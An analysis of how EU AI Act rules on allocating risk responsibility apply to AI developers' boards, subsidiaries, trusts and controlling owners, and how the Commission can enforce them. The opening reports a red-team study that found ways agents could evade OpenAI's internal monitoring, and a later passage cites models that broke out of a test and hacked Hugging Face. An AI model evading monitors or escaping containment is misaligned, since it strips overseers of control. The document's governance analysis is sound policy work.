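For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, were given deep access and spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways an agent could avoid being monitored. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since written, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

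Anyone at OpenAI who relied on that system to oversee or monitor risk would have had incomplete information. A monitoring executive of the kind the Code describes should notice that a whole stage of training is not monitored, and either have the gap fixed or report it to the overseers. OpenAI's public summary does not identify such an executive, so outsiders cannot tell whether somebody knew about the gap and accepted it, or whether nobody was responsible for looking for gaps.

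The other review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling the danger out, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

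METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a reason not to treat public summaries as a fair sample of what the AI Office receives. The board and the Trust also receive Risk Reports, so they may have known more than the public did, but they may not have drawn the same conclusion as METR.

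Neither review graded how the companies allocate responsibility. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* comes closer, with criteria for an executive risk officer who has sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. These are nearly equivalent to three of the Code's four responsibilities. But the grades depend on what a company has included in its framework, so a developer could earn credit for an internal audit function that has never examined a model.

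### Did companies relabel what they already had?

Critics of the Code suspect that it asked little of its signatories. In its analysis *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists an "industry-dominated process" among the Code's weaknesses and complains that the final decisions "leaned heavily on existing corporate practices and frameworks". If the drafters modelled the rules on what companies were already doing, signatories could comply by redescribing committees they already had.

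The dates give this charge some support. OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, more than a year before the Code. The committee could already delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris. When OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said it was applying relevant parts of its existing approach to specific legal obligations. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer before October 2024, when it expanded the post's duties. The May 2025 version of its policy, two months before the final Code, included a yearly outside review of procedure.

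The clearest step OpenAI has taken to meet the EU rules is to give its Irish board an oversight role. The public document states only that the directors will see material changes to the framework, not what else they will receive or whether they can stop a release.

The companies reply that the Code was meant to write down good existing practice. According to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, the company's earlier safety work helped to produce a workable Code "based on industry best practices". CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that Anthropic, when announcing its intention to sign, said the Code matched its long-standing values. The Code's definition of best practice partly supports the companies, because it depends on what providers themselves accept.

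Anthropic made a good argument about SB 53 for codifying what companies already do, which is that a company cannot quietly abandon a practice when competition increases if the law requires it. Anthropic's own voluntary policy has changed. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The February 2026 version replaced this with plans for the company and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic kept similar governance commitments, but it was free to drop those too. A signatory that abolished its monitoring role would have to change its Framework, record the reason and give the new version to the AI Office.

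Existing practice was also evidence of what was feasible. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft of the Code with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. A developer that already has a committee like the one described in a measure has little basis for arguing that such a committee is impossible to run. The comparison was not meant to assess compliance.

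The Code asks for more than current practice in places. METR notes in its sample framework that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A company that merely describes its old structure in EU terms may fall short.

Relabelling an existing body or role does little harm when it already has the independence and authority that the Code calls for, as with a board committee that could delay releases in 2024 and is named in a compliance document in 2026. Relabelling does more harm when the existing role fits the Code's requirements badly, as with an officer who both approves releases and oversees the policy behind them.

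Any real effect of the Code would probably be easiest to see in assurance, since developers had least of it before the Code. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that the audits in OpenAI's framework were part of its security controls, and that xAI and Meta did not mention auditors. OpenAI's 2026 summary still describes security audits, but it does not mention anyone who reports to the overseers on risk management as a whole. On the public evidence, this is the strongest point in the critics' favour, though the full Framework may include such a person.

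OpenAI's May framework and Anthropic's July policy came out before the European Commission published its checklist for allocating responsibility, so the next versions will be a fairer test of how the companies carry out the requirement. OpenAI has promised to reassess its framework at least once every 12 months, and its lawyers will consider changes in regulatory guidance, among other factors.

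## How do these duties fit different boards and owners?

The Code's signatories include listed American groups, a French start-up and a company with a trust that helps choose its directors. Measure 8.1 can fit nearly all of them if each works out which of its bodies manages and which supervises. It fits worst where the person being supervised can dismiss the supervisors.

### Why the Code refers to a "management body"

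The term "management body" comes from EU banking law, which has to work in countries where companies have one board and in countries where they have two. *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), the main directive on bank supervision, therefore defines a bank's management body by what it does. The body sets the bank's strategy and oversees management's decisions, and it includes "the persons who effectively direct the business". The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) likewise covers single boards, dual boards and any other structure, and favours none of them.

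The Code's glossary, which Zacherl reproduces, gives a slightly different definition. It describes "a corporate organ" with an executive and a supervisory function, and does not mention the people who effectively direct the business.

This omission matters for American companies, where the head of research is usually an employee and not a director. The presumption clause gives risk ownership to "members of the management body in its executive function". On a strict reading, hardly any American developer could use the clause. But its examples include a Head of Research and a vice-president, who seldom sit on a board in any country, so the drafters must have meant something broader. Bank law gives this reading some support, because the EBA treats people appointed by a management body to direct the business as part of the body's management function. However, bank law separately classifies senior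 managers who run the bank from day to day and answer to the management body. A bank's vice-president would probably be one of these managers, so the Code's executive function has to be wider than the banking one.

For banks, the directive requires each EU country to identify which bodies or members hold the two functions under its national law. Nobody does this for AI developers, so a signatory should state in its Framework which of its bodies supervises and which executives it counts as members. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (September 2025) warned that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures might conflict with companies' existing ideas of responsibility.

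### Companies with one board

OpenAI's main operating group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, a single board directs the business, appoints officers to run it and can delegate work to committees of directors.

Risk oversight fits this structure easily, because the board can give it to a committee of outside directors. Risk ownership and monitoring also fit if the officers count as part of the management body. Assurance is harder at a private company. The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not, and neither exchange's rules apply to unlisted companies. A private developer could have its board committee appoint a head of internal audit whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone.

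The chief executive of an American company usually sits on the board and sometimes chairs it. Such a board can still supervise, but the chief executive is then judging their own decisions. The presumption clause avoids this if the risk committee consists of non-executive directors. The clause still allows the chief executive to chair the full board, which decides who sits on the committee.

Bank law is stricter and bars the chair of a bank's supervisory function from also being its chief executive, unless the bank justifies the arrangement and its supervisor agrees. The European Central Bank relied on this rule when it refused to let the chairs of four French cooperative banks also hold an executive role. The General Court of the European Union upheld the refusal in *Cause riunite da T-133/16 a T-136/16* (2018). According to the judgment, the rule is meant to ensure that non-executive members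 constructively challenge the bank's strategy.

The European Banking Federation (EBF) disputes the value of this separation. In its comments on the EBA's draft, it argued that no empirical evidence justifies preferring a non-executive chair, and that past crises had exposed banks to similar failures whether they had one board or two, and an executive or non-executive chair. The federation represents the companies that the rule restricts, but its historical point is reasonable. It shows that separating the two jobs is not enough to make supervision work, though not that a chief executive can supervise themselves. A developer that wants to keep an executive chair could let the risk committee set its own agenda, hire its own advisers and meet the chief risk officer without the chief executive.

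### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware directors already have a duty that resembles risk oversight. It is named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after federal investigations into payments to doctors. In 1996 a Delaware judge, approving a settlement with shareholders, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. The state's Supreme Court adopted the idea in 2006 and described two kinds of breach, which are failing to set up any reporting system and setting one up but consciously ignoring its reports.

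The case of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, shows what the duty means for a company with one dominant danger. Listeria in its products killed three people in 2015. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, did not require managers to report on food safety, and had no regular discussion of it recorded in the minutes. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019 because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. A shareholder could make a similar argument about model safety at a company that makes only AI models.

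Caremark claims are still hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith. A board that set up a mediocre oversight system and read its reports will usually be safe. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors to account for ignoring the law than for misjudging a business risk, so the AI rules could make a difference. Before they existed, a board that ignored dangerous capabilities could say it had made a business decision. Now that the AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to manage these risks, the same inattention looks more like a failure to oversee compliance with the law.

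However, the duty has a narrower purpose than the Code. Directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. If criminals used the company's model to attack a hospital, the hospital's patients could not bring a Caremark claim.

A Delaware court extended the duty to officers in January 2023. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must also gather information and report problems upwards, generally within their own area of responsibility. A chief executive's area is the whole company, and a chief compliance officer's may be almost as wide. Other officers may also have to report a danger outside their area if the warning is glaring enough. Officers, like directors,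 breach the duty only if they act in bad faith. The court denied Fairhurst's first motion to dismiss the claim against him, but it dismissed the claims against the directors a few weeks later.

This decision gives the allocation of responsibility under Commitment 8 some legal weight inside a Delaware company. Suppose the Framework makes the Head of Research responsible for cyber risk, and an engineer tells them that a model has broken out of its test environment. If the Head of Research deliberately suppressed the report, the Framework would be good evidence that the risk was their responsibility, and they would find it hard to argue that it was someone else's.

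### Companies with two boards

A German public company (*Aktiengesellschaft*) has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and monitors the managers. Nobody can sit on both boards at once. Risk oversight fits this structure easily because the law already separates overseers from executives.

The separation also prevents the supervisory board from taking over management tasks, so it could not decide for itself how long to test a model. It can require the managers to get its consent for particular kinds of decision, and a German developer could include the release of any model with systemic risk among them. If the board refused consent, the managers could ask the shareholders to override the refusal, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

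The management board is collectively responsible for the company, but its members normally divide the work into portfolios such as research, sales and finance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set conditions for this division in 2018, in a case about the managers of a private limited company. The division must be clear and unambiguous, all the managers must support it, and every task must go to someone suitable. Certain matters must stay with the managers as a group. These conditions are more precise than the Code's instruction to "clearly define" responsibilities, and a signatory could use them as a test. The court did not require a written document, but the Code requires a description in the Framework.

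Board members who have handed a task to a colleague must still watch how the colleague performs it, and step in if something seems wrong. In the best-known example, a Munich court in 2013 ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, the former finance chief of the engineering company Siemens, to pay €15 million over failures in the company's system for preventing bribery, although he later settled for less. The court treated the system as a duty of the whole management board. It found, among other faults, that the board had not clearly given any member the main responsibility for compliance.

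Risk ownership therefore fits well. The remaining collective duty is an advantage because, if the member in charge of research plays down a dangerous test result, the finance chief cannot simply treat it as a research matter.

Risk support and monitoring are harder to fit to a German management board, because every member shares responsibility for the whole business, including research. The presumption clause bars monitors who are also responsible for research. Read literally, that would disqualify every member and make this part of the clause useless in Germany, so it makes more sense to apply the ban only to members whose own portfolio includes research. The board's rules of procedure could confirm that the chief risk officer has no research or product portfolio and may take a disagreement straight to the supervisory board.

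Assurance also needs some adjustment, because German internal auditors traditionally work for the management board. Since 2021, members of a listed company's audit committee have been able to get information from the heads of relevant departments through the committee's chair, without asking the management board first. An AI developer could go further and have its head of internal audit report regularly to the supervisory board.

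### Companies with a controlling owner

An independent committee is less secure in a controlled company, where one shareholder or group can elect or remove the board. Suppose the founder holds 60% of the votes in Larkfield, a fictional Delaware company with the standard rules. If the risk committee refuses to approve a release on Monday, the founder can remove its members by signing a document, without giving a reason or calling a shareholders' meeting. The founder could then have a new committee in place to approve the release on Tuesday.

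Before that happens, the committee can still demand the test results, put its objections in the minutes and make the founder overrule it openly. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, the company must normally disclose this within four business days. The other shareholders may also sue. Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors of Meta settled a Caremark claim over users' privacy in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

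Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he held about 61% of the shareholder votes in 2025. Meta has not signed the Code, but if it did, it could easily assign risk ownership because Zuckerberg can settle any dispute between executives. Meta's audit and risk oversight committee could oversee systemic risk, but its members would be supervising Zuckerberg, who decides whether they keep their seats.

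In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to fix this weakness in privacy oversight at Meta, then called Facebook. As part of a $5 billion settlement, it required the company to create an independent privacy committee of its board. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and only a supermajority could remove them. A controlled AI developer could use its charter to give similar protection to the directors who oversee systemic risk. The majority needed for removal would have to be larger than the owner's share of the votes, or the owner could still remove them alone.

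Control of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more divided. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes in 2025, so they could replace the board jointly but not individually. In 2025 Alphabet settled a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing it to antitrust penalties. The company agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. That committee would be a natural choice to oversee systemic risk, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with AI safety.

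Google DeepMind's internal safety councils are better suited to risk support and monitoring than to oversight. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. The simplest fix is for the councils to report to Alphabet's board committee and for Alphabet to record when they must report.

The hardest case is xAI. SpaceX, the rocket company led by Elon Musk, acquired it on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Before SpaceX's public share sale, Musk held 12.3% of its ordinary Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Together they gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026).

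Under the prospectus, Class B shareholders can elect a majority of the board on their own. As long as Musk held most of the Class B shares, he could therefore still choose that majority, even if he sold enough Class A shares to lose his majority of the overall vote. He would also be chief executive, chief technical officer and chair of the nine-member board, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

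Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from the rule that most directors must be independent, and SpaceX said it would rely on such exemptions. The company must still have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, as the financial news site Multibagg AI reported. This committee could oversee systemic risk under the presumption clause. But "independent" in stock exchange rules mainly means that a director has no job or significant business with the company, so a director who owes their seat to Musk can still qualify.

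Monitoring is weak for the same reason. A chief risk officer who objected to a release would be opposing Musk, who is in charge of technology, runs the company and controls the board. Shareholders may be less of a check than in Delaware, because SpaceX is a Texas company. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require investors to hold a minimum stake, set at up to 3% of the shares, before they can sue on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in SpaceX would cost billions of dollars. The most useful fix would be to let only shareholders other than Musk remove the directors who oversee AI risk. If Musk refused, SpaceX could rely more on outside assurance by hiring an auditor on a multi-year contract and promising to give the AI Office the auditor's reports unedited.

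### Which company in a group is the provider?

The AI Act places these duties on the provider, the company under whose name the model is on the EU market. Large developers are groups of companies, and one may employ the researchers while another owns the brand and a third signs contracts with European customers.

OpenAI treats its Irish subsidiary as the provider in the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models also made an Irish company the contracting party for European users, although Meta's researchers developed the models elsewhere. At Google, the provider is probably the company that offers Gemini under the Google name, even if DeepMind's staff built it, because the definition includes companies that have a model developed by somebody else. For xAI, the Commission's list of signatories still names the business that SpaceX bought. If SpaceX now places the models on the market under its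 own name, it may have become the provider, in which case it should make sure that its signature covers the right company.

The choice affects all four responsibilities. If the provider is an Irish subsidiary, its directors may have no authority over the Head of Research, who works for another company in California. In that case, the subsidiary could not on its own assign risk ownership to the executives whose work creates the risk, as the Code calls for. Measure 8.1 refers to "all levels of the organisation", which makes most sense if the organisation is the whole group.

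The same reading allows the parent company to carry out the oversight. A committee of the parent's board may count as "another suitable independent body", even though it is not part of the subsidiary's management body. It is also closer to the important decisions, since the group may have finished training a model by the time the Irish directors hear about it.

Bank law suggests that the subsidiary should keep a real role as well. The EBA says that a parent bank must make sure governance arrangements are consistent and well integrated across its group, and warns that EU subsidiaries of foreign banks cannot be "empty shells". The AI Act has no equivalent rules for groups, but its fines fall on the provider, so the provider's directors need to know what they are answering for. A sensible arrangement would give oversight to the parent's committee and let the subsidiary's directors see the same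 reports. A written agreement within the group would let those directors keep a model off the EU market.

### Trusts and foundations as overseers

The Code does not define "suitable independent body". Its glossary defines only "independent external", which covers people with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The drafters did not use that stricter term for overseers, so a body inside the corporate group can probably qualify if it is independent of the executives it supervises. It must also get information regularly and have some way to act on it. The Code treats oversight by a board committee and oversight by a body outside the board as alternatives, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores them as separate criteria, so a company can earn credit for both.

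Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is strongly independent. Its trustees choose their own successors, and it can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. This largely solves the problem of the controlling owner, because no founder or investor can replace the whole board. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

The Trust is less well suited to regular supervision, because choosing good directors is different from checking how the company tests its models. Anthropic would have a stronger case under the presumption clause if a board committee had the main responsibility for oversight and the Trust could replace directors who neglected it. If Anthropic wanted the Trust to be the overseer, the trustees would need their own staff, regular meetings with the executive who monitors risk, and a written mandate to review the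 company's processes. Anthropic's structure fits the clause least well on the separation of risk ownership from monitoring, which the Trust does nothing to provide.

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares in OpenAI Group in a restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The foundation controls the company through special rights to appoint and remove its directors, rather than through the size of its stake.

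The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a better candidate for oversight than the Irish board that OpenAI has chosen for EU purposes. Under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but most of the Foundation's other directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, did at the time of the restructuring. The committee is therefore not fully separate from the company, but it should still qualify for the oversight role if its members hold no executive job.

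OpenAI could fix the mismatch by naming the Foundation's committee as the main overseer in its EU Framework, alongside the Irish directors. The presumption clause allows "one or multiple" independent bodies. The company should then also say whose decision prevails if the Irish board approves a release that the committee wants to stop.

### Mistral and the French simplified company

Mistral AI is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), a company form popular with French start-ups. The law requires an SAS to have a president who represents it, but leaves nearly everything else, including whether to have a board, to its articles of association.

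In an SAS, risk ownership is easy to assign because the president and senior managers can divide the work as they like. Risk oversight is harder to assign because, under French law, an SAS may have no one except its shareholders to supervise the president. The EBA deals with a similar problem at banks whose owners take some decisions directly, and expects those decisions to follow its guidelines as far as possible. But shareholders who meet a few times a year cannot supervise how a developer tests its models.

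The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee when it invested €1.3 billion in September 2025. ASML described the seat as an advisory role. A committee that only gives advice would probably not count as a suitable independent body. Its members may also represent investors who want fast growth.

Mistral could fix this without changing its legal form. Its shareholders could amend the articles to create a supervisory committee with a majority of independent members, full access to test results and the right to question the president. The head of internal audit could report to the same committee, so that the company's assurance providers would have somebody to report to. The articles should also make the committee hard to abolish, because shareholders in an SAS can usually vote to remove a supervisory body they have created.

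## How can the EU enforce the requirement?

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the AI Act, but not merely for breaking Measure 8.1, because the Code is voluntary. A poor allocation of responsibility may still help prove that a provider broke the Act. Between August and early December 2026, the Commission sent many developers requests for information but announced no fines.

### The legal force of the Code

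The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk comes from Article 55 of the Act, and the Code describes one way to fulfil it. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the Code is guidance on existing obligations and creates no new ones. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", which do not include Measure 8.1.

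A signatory that never assigns responsibility for a risk has broken its commitment under Measure 8.1, but not necessarily the Act. To establish a breach of the Act, the Commission would have to show that the company also failed to do something Article 55 requires, such as assessing a risk that nobody had been assigned to assess. If the company's tests and safeguards were adequate anyway, it could still have complied with the Act.

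Breaking the Measure still has consequences. A signatory that does so can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it manages risk properly, and must convince the Commission in some other way. It may also lose some of the Commission's goodwill. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories increased trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

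Providers that have not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Meta, for instance, would not have to adopt the Code's four responsibilities, but it would need to explain how its own arrangements make sure somebody assesses each risk and acts on the result.

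Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give providers more protection than the Code does. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission would have to rebut that presumption. A provider that follows the Code only has evidence in its favour, which the Commission can weigh against other evidence.

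Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. If the standard did not cover who is responsible for risk, Measure 8.1 could lose most of its legal significance.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law amending the Act, removed one way of making the Code apply more widely. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act did not define. On one reading, all providers would have had to show compliance through the approved code, including those that had refused to sign it. The amended text, as reproduced in *Article 56*, no longer contains this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states.

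As a fallback, the Commission can write common rules for providers if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Those rules could include a duty to allocate responsibility that binds Meta as well as the signatories. But the Commission and the Board judged the present Code adequate in August 2025, so the AI Office would first have to conclude otherwise.

### Information requests, evaluations, measures and fines

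The Commission has had four enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Information requests are the most useful of these for checking an allocation of responsibility, because most of the allocation is recorded in documents. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask for the documents that a provider must draw up under the Act and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. That could include board minutes, job descriptions and budgets. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

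Evaluations are tests of the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can carry one out if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board first, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. This power is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 countries that have no frontier developer and found that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

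*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating models, allows the European Commission to request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

An evaluation can show that a model helps with cyberattacks, but not which executive should have prevented this. Officials could ask the provider who is responsible before the evaluation, because Article 92 lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures.

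The power to request measures fits Commitment 8 less well. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but that part of the provision does not mention Article 55. To have a provider reorganise its risk management, the Commission would probably have to use the part on mitigation measures, which applies only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would be a drastic response to poorly defined responsibilities.

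A broader reading is possible because a recital to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says the Commission should be able to enforce "the obligations" through requests for appropriate measures, without excluding Article 55. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its wording, so a provider would have a reasonable argument against a request that relied on this recital.

Fines support the other three powers. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, mishandles a request for information, fails to carry out a requested measure or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but the Act as amended in July 2026 applies the 3% maximum to all four types of violation.

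In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens a case that might lead to a fine. If it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market.

### Older and unreleased models

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. This deadline makes little difference to how large developers assign responsibility. A company that has released a newer model with systemic risk already needs people to manage that model's risks, and the same people will usually manage the older models' risks.

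Unreleased models are a bigger difficulty. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act has a gap here because its duties depend on placing a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development. Its example is the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

The gap may be narrower than this suggests. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its release and use. If a company later sells the model, the Commission could therefore ask who was responsible for it during training. The Commission would have a weaker case if the company never released the model.

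### How a case could develop

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, never rewrote its vague first Framework, even after the weekend when its model gave help with growing a dangerous virus.

The AI Office already has the Framework, so an official could begin with an informal question about what "senior leadership" means. If the answer is vague, the Commission could send a formal request for:

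- the job title of everyone who had authority to restrict the model that weekend, with the document that gave them the authority;
- the messages that the Head of Research and the Head of Product exchanged about the flaw;
- any board minutes that discuss systemic risk;
- the safety team's budget and its share of Larkfield's computing power.

Some of the answers should be in records that Larkfield has to keep as a signatory. Under Measure 10.1, it must have detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into other systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. It must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep track of its processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk. Larkfield can store these records in different places, as long as it can compile them when the AI Office asks.

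Measure 10.1 does not expressly require a list of responsible people, since the allocation of responsibility belongs in the Framework. The records kept under Measure 10.1 are most informative when read alongside the Framework. If Larkfield's Framework made the Head of Research responsible for release decisions, but the records showed that the Head of Product had approved the last three releases alone, the AI Office would know that Larkfield had not followed its own allocation.

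If Larkfield replied that the Head of Product had always been in charge of incidents, when nobody had ever told the Head of Product so, the Commission could fine it for a misleading answer without proving that it mismanaged any risk. The misleading answer would probably be easier to prove than an infringement of Article 55, so a false account of who was responsible could cost a company more than admitting that responsibility was unclear.

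If Larkfield's answers are honest but incomplete, the AI Office can evaluate the model to find out whether the trick that unlocked the virus instructions still works. Larkfield could also try to end the matter by offering commitments. Under Article 93, the Commission can make a provider's commitments to mitigate a systemic risk legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Governance arrangements count as mitigations under the Code, so Larkfield could offer to appoint a Chief Risk Officer and give one executive the authority to withdraw a model at any hour. Once the Commission made that offer binding, Larkfield would have to keep these otherwise voluntary arrangements, and the Commission could reopen the case if it didn't.

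Without such a settlement, the Commission would have to prove an infringement of Article 55. Its best argument would be that Larkfield knew about a serious risk from Saturday noon and did not mitigate it until Monday. The unclear Framework would explain the delay and show that it was more than bad luck.

The Commission must also prove that Larkfield acted intentionally or negligently. The Act does not define these words, but the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar ones in a December 2023 data protection case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. The court held that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the breach to an identified person, even if the company's management did not know about it. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised it was breaking the law.

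If the court took the same approach to the AI Act, Larkfield could not defend itself by arguing that no individual was at fault because no individual was in charge. Its signature would also count against it, because a company that has promised to define responsibilities clearly can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger of not doing so.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send Larkfield its preliminary findings. Larkfield then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. The draft rules had allowed only 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. During the consultation, CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, had called for stronger rights of defence.

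Larkfield also receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and experts whom it names in advance can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not show the confidential parts to anyone at Larkfield. Neither they nor Larkfield can see the Commission's internal documents.

If the Commission fines Larkfield, the company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

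### How large could the fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies when turnover is above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Fixed amount | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €15 million | €600 million |

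The fixed amount is relatively harsh on small companies. If Larkfield has a turnover of €200 million, its maximum fine is 7.5% of turnover, two and a half times the rate for the larger company. A start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold almost nothing could still face a fine of €15 million.

These are upper limits. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so the fine for an unclear Framework that harmed nobody should be far below the maximum. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code. This will usually favour signatories, but a signatory that ignored the relevant commitment would have little claim to a lower fine.

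For corporate groups, it is uncertain whose turnover determines the maximum fine. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "provider". The Act's article on fines for most other breaches uses "undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a whole group of companies. If the provider is a small Irish subsidiary, counting only its own turnover would make the maximum much lower. The Act requires fines to be dissuasive, which favours counting the whole group's turnover, but no court has decided this.

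### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, probably on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office, gives that date for the first requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. 虎嗅网's summary dates them to 29 August, but the text of the Chinese article suggests that this was when the Commission confirmed them.

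Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had questioned some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

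These published topics do not include the allocation of responsibility. A full answer about safety recommendations might have to explain who decides whether to accept them, but Virkkunen did not mention executives, board committees or auditors. The Commission has not published the requests, but Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, some of which may have dealt with governance.

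The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but it must follow up with a formal decision before it can fine a company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a company that doesn't reply risks a fine only after a second request. Article 101 of the Act does not mention this extra step.

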